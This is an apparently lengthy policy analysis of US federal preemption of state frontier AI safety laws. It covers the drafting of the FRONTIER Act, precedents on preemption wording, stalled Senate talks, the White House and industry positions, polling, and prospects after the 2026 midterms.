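The sponsors kept borrowing from state laws as they revised the draft. The June version gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, required no ownership filings, and did not list deception of developers by their own models as a reportable incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that each of these provisions differed from some or all of the state laws. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act's text had a 72-hour deadline, an ownership register and a category for deceptive models. The sponsors may have had other reasons for the changes, but each one brought the federal text closer to a rule already enacted in at least one state.

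States, which CSIS calls "laboratories of democracy", can also try out ideas that Congress is still debating. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations after its legislators considered and dropped a licensing system much like the one in the federal bills. If Virginia later licenses them, Congress could see whether enough qualified organizations apply before relying on them nationally.

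States would matter most as a backstop if a federal office lost its staff or a Commerce Secretary neglected it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". State officials in both parties have resisted losing this role. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

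A floor also leaves more ways to correct a mistake. Under a ceiling, only Congress could strengthen a weak federal rule, and Bullock observes that state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. He fears that a ceiling would keep an inadequate 2026 framework in place indefinitely. Under a floor, if a state went too far, its legislature could repeal the law, a court could strike it down, or Congress could override it, as it did with Vermont's food labels. This argument is strong while nobody knows what good AI rules look like, but it would weaken if several large states began to impose incompatible requirements, because developers would bear the cost until someone resolved the conflict.

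### How the wording decides the outcome

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deploying a model, including choosing training objectives, adjusting weights and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on activities after deployment.

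Congress has used both broader and narrower phrases in other laws:

- **"Relating to"** is much broader. It can displace any state law that refers to the federal subject or has a connection with it. A 1978 law bars states from enforcing laws relating to airline prices. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this stopped states from using their ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.
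- **"Expressly regulates"** is narrower. Congress used it in the CAN-SPAM Act, a 2003 law on commercial email. A judge mainly has to read the state law and see whether it names and regulates the federal subject.

"Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between them. According to Bullock, no existing preemption law uses the phrase, so no precedent settles what it means. He thinks a court would probably look at what a state law does as well as what it mentions, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

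That case concerned a California law that barred slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk for human consumption or selling their meat. Federal rules let inspectors approve some pigs in that condition, and the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to federal requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that its sales ban regulated only what happened after slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Under California's argument, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

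California lost this case because Congress had expressly limited state power over slaughterhouse operations. It won the later case about confined pigs, in which the challengers relied on the Constitution's general protection of interstate commerce.

A judge could apply the same reasoning to AI. If a state banned the sale of models that weren't trained in a certain way, it would in effect be requiring developers to train them that way. But Bullock acknowledges that the meat law's wording is broader than the June draft's, so his prediction is an informed guess.

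### Three state laws under the June draft

The table shows how each phrase might affect three kinds of state law when followed by "the development of any artificial intelligence model." The table leaves out the draft's separate exemptions.

| State law | "Relating to" | "Specifically regulating" | "Expressly regulates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier transparency law | Overrides it | Almost certainly overrides it | Probably overrides it |
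| Child-safety chatbot law | Probably overrides it if it affects training | Depends on whether a company can comply without changing the model | Overrides it only if the text itself regulates development |
| General consumer-protection law | Could block some uses of it | Leaves it in place | Leaves it in place |

SB 53, California's frontier transparency law, makes large developers publish and follow a plan for assessing models before release. The June draft counted these assessments as development, so it would almost certainly override this part of the law. The effect on SB 53's other duties is less certain. For example, if someone stole a model's weights a year after its release, California could argue that a duty to report the theft concerns a post-deployment activity. A court might therefore strike down only part of the law.

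Suppose a state requires companies to stop chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected, but Bullock is unsure. He says Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act might be preempted, because companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models.

Each view fits a different kind of rule. A company can check users' ages or display a warning without changing the model, so those requirements would probably remain valid. If a state instead prohibited the chatbot from giving certain answers, the law's validity could depend on the available technology and change over time. A company might comply today by filtering the model's answers. If filters proved too easy to evade and only retraining worked, the company could argue that the state was regulating development.

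California's unfair competition law is a general consumer-protection law that applies to every business, so the June draft would exempt it from preemption. Attorney General Bonta, who wants a court to stop some of OpenAI's testing, could still use that law against the company because the exemption depends on the law he uses rather than the order he seeks.

The exemption has an odd effect on states that write laws specifically for AI. Texas bans companies from developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override that ban. Texas could still prosecute people under its general laws against such material, but it would not be able to enforce its ban on developing the systems.

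### From a national standard to a floor

The White House made its own recommendation on March 20, 2026, as Trump's December order required. It repeated the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AI Law Wiki's *GUARDRAILS Act Repeal AI Moratorium 2026* (2026) reports that the White House recommended preempting state laws across seven policy areas. House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act that week to counter the administration's approach. By late April, no committee had held a hearing on the bill.

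In June, Obernolte and Trahan offered states more federal duties in return for preemption. In July, they also narrowed the preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors, regulate those who use or deploy AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

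Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But the bill does not define "new". The word might mean any duty a state adopts after the bill becomes law, which would leave the three existing laws in place. It might also mean any duty the federal law does not already impose, which would block only the parts of those laws that go further. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but the audits start in 2028, so lawyers could dispute whether that duty is new even under the first reading.

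The clause also covers more than the laws it targets. Its section on incident reporting applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring the model to be powerful or the danger catastrophic. If a state required the developer of a small medical model to tell the health department whenever a software fault led to wrong diagnoses, the federal bill might block that law, even though the bill itself would require nothing of the developer. ARI warns that the clause could affect laws protecting patients and consumers. A judge might exclude such laws by relying on the section's heading, which refers to frontier AI, but Congress could easily put that limit in the text.

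At the same time, the clause omits some of the strictest rules a state could write. It covers disclosure, auditing and incident reports, but not a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons or a requirement to maintain a means of shutting a model down. Read literally, the bill would stop California from requiring another safety document but let it prohibit a dangerous release. Developers could still argue that such a ban interferes with the purposes of the federal law, since courts can set aside state laws for that reason too. The sponsors probably did not intend to block the lighter requirements while leaving courts to decide whether states can impose the stricter ones.

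Trahan's revision of November 19 would replace this clause with "floor preemption", so state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. She has not released the full text. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors took the same position that day. Representative Sara Jacobs called their plan "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards.

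A federal minimum also needs careful drafting, because it is not always obvious which law is more protective. For example, federal law might require a brief confidential report within 72 hours, while a state requires a detailed public report within 15 days. Congress could avoid this dispute by keeping both requirements and overriding a state law only when a company cannot obey both it and the federal law.

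### Replacing only matching duties

One compromise would override a state duty only when a federal duty of the same kind replaces it. Bullock calls this "a very reasonable compromise" and expects that most AI safety advocates would support the June draft, or at least stop opposing it, if the draft clearly overrode no other state duties.

The draft would have done more than replace state laws with federal ones. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists two California laws that it would have overridden without an equivalent. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The other requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark images, audio and video made with AI, and the draft would have replaced part of that requirement with voluntary standards. There may be good reasons to spare small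 developers the paperwork on training data, but doing so without a federal equivalent is deregulation.

Timing is another weakness, and the July bill shares it. ARI objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework until January 1, 2028. On the timetable worked out earlier, licensed verifiers might not deliver their first report until July 2029. Meanwhile, states could not adopt new audit requirements.

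Congress could replace state laws without leaving gaps in coverage by suspending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect, and only for companies that owe the federal duty. A small developer exempt from federal reporting would then still have to obey its state's reporting law. If Congress prefers to set a minimum, it could still spare companies much of the duplicate reporting by letting them send their federal report to every state. States that wanted more information could ask for a supplement.

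### Expiry dates

The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay involved as courts decided cases and the technology changed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced had no expiry date for preemption, which ARI considers a serious defect.

Bullock's main objection to the draft's preemption is that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be much clearer than they are now. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could reproduce a given capability with less than half a percent of the computation needed today (1/6³ = 1/216).

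Temporary preemption can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. By the time such a ban is due to expire, companies have built their businesses around it and lobby to keep it.

When preemption expires, it matters whether the federal duties expire with it. If they do, states can fill the gap, but developers may suddenly face old state laws again. If the duties continue, they become a minimum that states can exceed. Keeping the duties is safer because no state has to pass an emergency law to replace protections that Congress failed to renew. An expiry date is a useful safeguard in a law that overrides state rules, but it doesn't help with a danger that appears in the first year.

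### State enforcement of federal rules

State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would let them receive developers' reports and sue for penalties or a court order. Companies would still have one set of rules, but states could enforce them even if a presidential administration chose not to.

Trahan's office compares the arrangement to the federal law on children's online privacy, which states can enforce. In 2019 New York joined the Federal Trade Commission in a case against Google and YouTube under that law. The companies agreed to pay $170 million, including $34 million to New York.

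The July text would let the Justice Department prevent some state suits. A state would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing. If the U.S. attorney general sued first, states could not sue over the same violations while the federal case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case. That case could resume only if the federal claims were dismissed without a binding decision on their merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle for a small sum and probably end the state's case. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states join the federal suit and object to a weak settlement.

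The power to enforce a federal law also does not replace the power to make rules, because state attorneys general cannot use that law against a new danger it does not cover. Trahan's office cites the Clean Air Act as a model, but that act lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants. It also allows California to seek permission for its own vehicle emission standards, which other states may copy.

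As a further compromise, Congress could follow the rule for cars by letting one state adopt stricter frontier rules and allowing the others to copy them exactly, so developers would never face more than two sets. California would be the obvious choice because many frontier developers have their headquarters there. But the arrangement would give one state's legislature unusual influence, and the federal government could withdraw the permission, as Congress and Trump did in 2025 when they revoked several of California's vehicle waivers. California sued to get them back.

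## What stands in the way of a federal law?

Members of both parties have sponsored frontier safety bills, but none had reached the president by early December 2026. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so either party can usually block one. The leaders who decide what comes to a vote were also divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want to legislate, President Trump thought he already had enough power over AI companies, and the three senators with the best chance of passing a bill could not agree on its terms.

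### The Senate talks

In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described the bill negotiated by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the one most likely to lead to action that year. Thune, the majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which would take up the bill, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, could help bring votes from her party.

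Newsquawk, a financial news service summarizing a report by Punchbowl, wrote that the three had earlier been nearly ready to propose a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Cruz also canceled a committee session on AI bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Whitford (2026) reports in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that Klobuchar promised on July 30 that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the recess.

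By September 11 the talks had produced an outline, according to Senate aides and others cited in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). It included the duty of care and the power to block unsafe models, and it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products.

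The outline left the hardest choices open:

- **Who runs the tests.** Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She was not one of the negotiators, but a bill she opposed would have had trouble winning Democratic votes.
- **How much power the government holds.** Negotiators had not settled how far officials could go in blocking a model. Cruz wanted a role for independent judges.
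- **What happens to state laws.** Cruz insisted that a federal standard deal with the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, so this dispute depended partly on the other two.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. On September 15, Thune was unsure it would get "any traction". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said he was frustrated that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

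Limited time was one obstacle. In mid-September the House had one week of work left before the November 3 election and the Senate had three. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But the leaders of both chambers could have made time for a bill they considered urgent. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Thune also had little reason to spend floor time on a bill that Trump seemed unlikely to sign.

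### Attempts to get a vote

Other senators pushed their own bills. In September Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their Risk Evaluation Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their argument that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley presented the bill as a modest step, saying the administration already did some testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it". This was a sensible pitch to Republicans, but Thune was committed to a different bill.

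A senator can also ask for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless someone objects. John Kennedy planned to try this on September 16 with his shutdown-switch bill, which would leave companies, not the government, in control of the switch. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session too.

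On September 29, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the AI Safety Board bill, which would create a board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards for developers. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that it did not address state laws, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

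The last reason is strong because the bill did not yet have a number, and Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a committee vote or a chance to amend the text. But Cruz had resisted milder measures too. In 2024 he and a few other Republicans kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One would have authorized the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The bills had bipartisan and industry support, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

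Warner said he had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Even if that is true, senators who want action could still oppose his bill. Cruz's objection does not show how many others would have voted against it.

### The White House

In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Rozen took Trump's remarks about existing powers as an indication that he would not sign a bill setting new rules.

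His administration's record is less consistent. Trump's December 2025 order called for federal legislation, and in March the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in July the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers. The accord Trump signed with technology executives on September 29 even said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

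Trump might therefore accept a law that overrode state rules and made the companies' own commitments legally binding, but he would be much less likely to accept one that created a powerful regulator and left state laws in place. Speaker Johnson stayed aligned with Trump. After the September 29 meeting, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

### What the companies want

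In September the largest AI companies were publicly asking for regulation, but each wanted a different law. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. In the states, OpenAI encourages legislatures to adopt similar rules, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois law.

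Anthropic's influence on federal legislation is harder to judge. The company wants binding rules, but disagreements with it reportedly delayed the Senate bill. Its draft, leaked in October, would require the Commerce Department to get a court's approval before stopping a model, so the department's powers may have been one of the disagreements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would support a verifiable pause in advanced AI development only if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely.

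Open-weight models divide the industry further. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, urged the administration to preserve access to them. Anthropic, which did not join them, opposes a general ban but wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. More than 200 start-ups and investors formed the Little Tech Association, which lobbies for open systems and stronger competition policy. Some supporters of open models also favor regulation. Microsoft, for example, wants compulsory testing of the most advanced models. But a testing law that made it harder to publish model weights would probably lose some of the industry's support.

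### Election money

AI companies and their investors also put money into the 2026 elections. The best-known group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a national framework instead of varied state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

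In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future had reported raising about six times that amount. Both figures measure fundraising and predate most of the campaign, so they do not show how much each side had spent by November.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, blames such money for Congress's inaction. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). His explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a law, as long as it overrides state laws. So its money is more likely to weaken a federal law than to prevent one. The campaign against Bores may matter more than the totals, because other legislators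 could see that they might be targeted too if they sponsor a safety bill.

### What the public wants

Polls show overwhelming support for some kind of regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Newsweek does not give the question wording or sample size.

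An older Gallup survey, conducted between April 25 and May 5, 2025, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. This is better evidence than the 91 percent figure because respondents had to weigh rules against slower development, though they weren't told how much slower it would be.

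In NBC's midterm exit poll, over half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of candidate for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). But the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity prices near a data center could have given the same answer as one worried about biological weapons.

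Congress cannot tell from these results which law to pass. The 91 percent who want guardrails would include both a voter who would be satisfied if companies published their safety plans and one who agrees with Senator Bernie Sanders that the government should pause advanced AI. The polls also do not show whether voters want the Energy Department or the Commerce Department to run the tests, or whether they think California should be free to add its own rules. The distrust of company leaders is more useful because it counts against Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves, but voters who distrust executives may not trust federal officials either.

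### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the others. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, and Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz at Commerce. This would help proposals for government testing and hurt those for preemption. Johnson will also lose control over what the House votes on.

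Republicans will still be able to block bills in the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote in a letter published on November 19 that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). They would then need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. Hawley already supports mandatory testing, but even with his vote, they would need at least three more.

In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Moran is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A caucus is an informal group with no power to advance a bill, but this one could help the sponsors of competing proposals agree on a single text and find Republican votes for it.

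### The dispute over a new committee

In his letter, Hickenlooper asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader, to consider a select committee on AI with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan version in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Several existing committees have a claim to some part of AI policy, but a new one could hire specialists and follow all of it.

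Senate Democrats are debating whether a select committee on AI is the best way to act quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The new committee would need members, staff and an agreed division of labor with existing committees, which rarely give up authority. Other committees would still have to write the law if the new one could only hold hearings. Letting it write bills might force the Commerce Committee to stop work on proposals it already understands.

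*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes a different plan. Van Hollen would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, set up a joint committee of both chambers, and have current committees oversee the industry. His priorities include mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The atomic energy committee was unusually powerful because it could send bills to both chambers. But critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

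How a committee works may matter as much as its powers. Hickok and Rotenberg fault Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023. That effort ended in a report and a spending goal of $32 billion a year, but no general AI law. A new committee could easily repeat this mistake by studying AI for another year without producing a law. Van Hollen's approach is better because Congress could vote on a bill while building the expertise to revise it.

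### The president's signature

Trump will be president until January 2029. If he vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, they would need 11 Republican votes.

Congress rarely overrides vetoes. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only once, in January 2021, on the annual defense bill. Many Republicans defied him to protect military pay and programs, but probably fewer would do so for a separate AI bill. Supporters of a safety law could attach it to a future defense bill, as supporters of preemption tried to do in 2025. The House's defense bill for 2027 already includes an AI incident reporting program, but only for the Pentagon. That bill passed by just 216 votes to 212, so adding a disputed AI law could endanger it.

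The alternative is a bargain with Trump. He has consistently asked Congress for preemption, so that would be the most obvious thing to offer him in return for audits and enforceable standards. But in November Trahan and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act committed to letting states go further than federal law. Replacing only state duties that have a federal equivalent might satisfy both sides, though Trump would have to accept more regulation than he wants and Democrats would have to give up some of the state powers they have just promised to protect.
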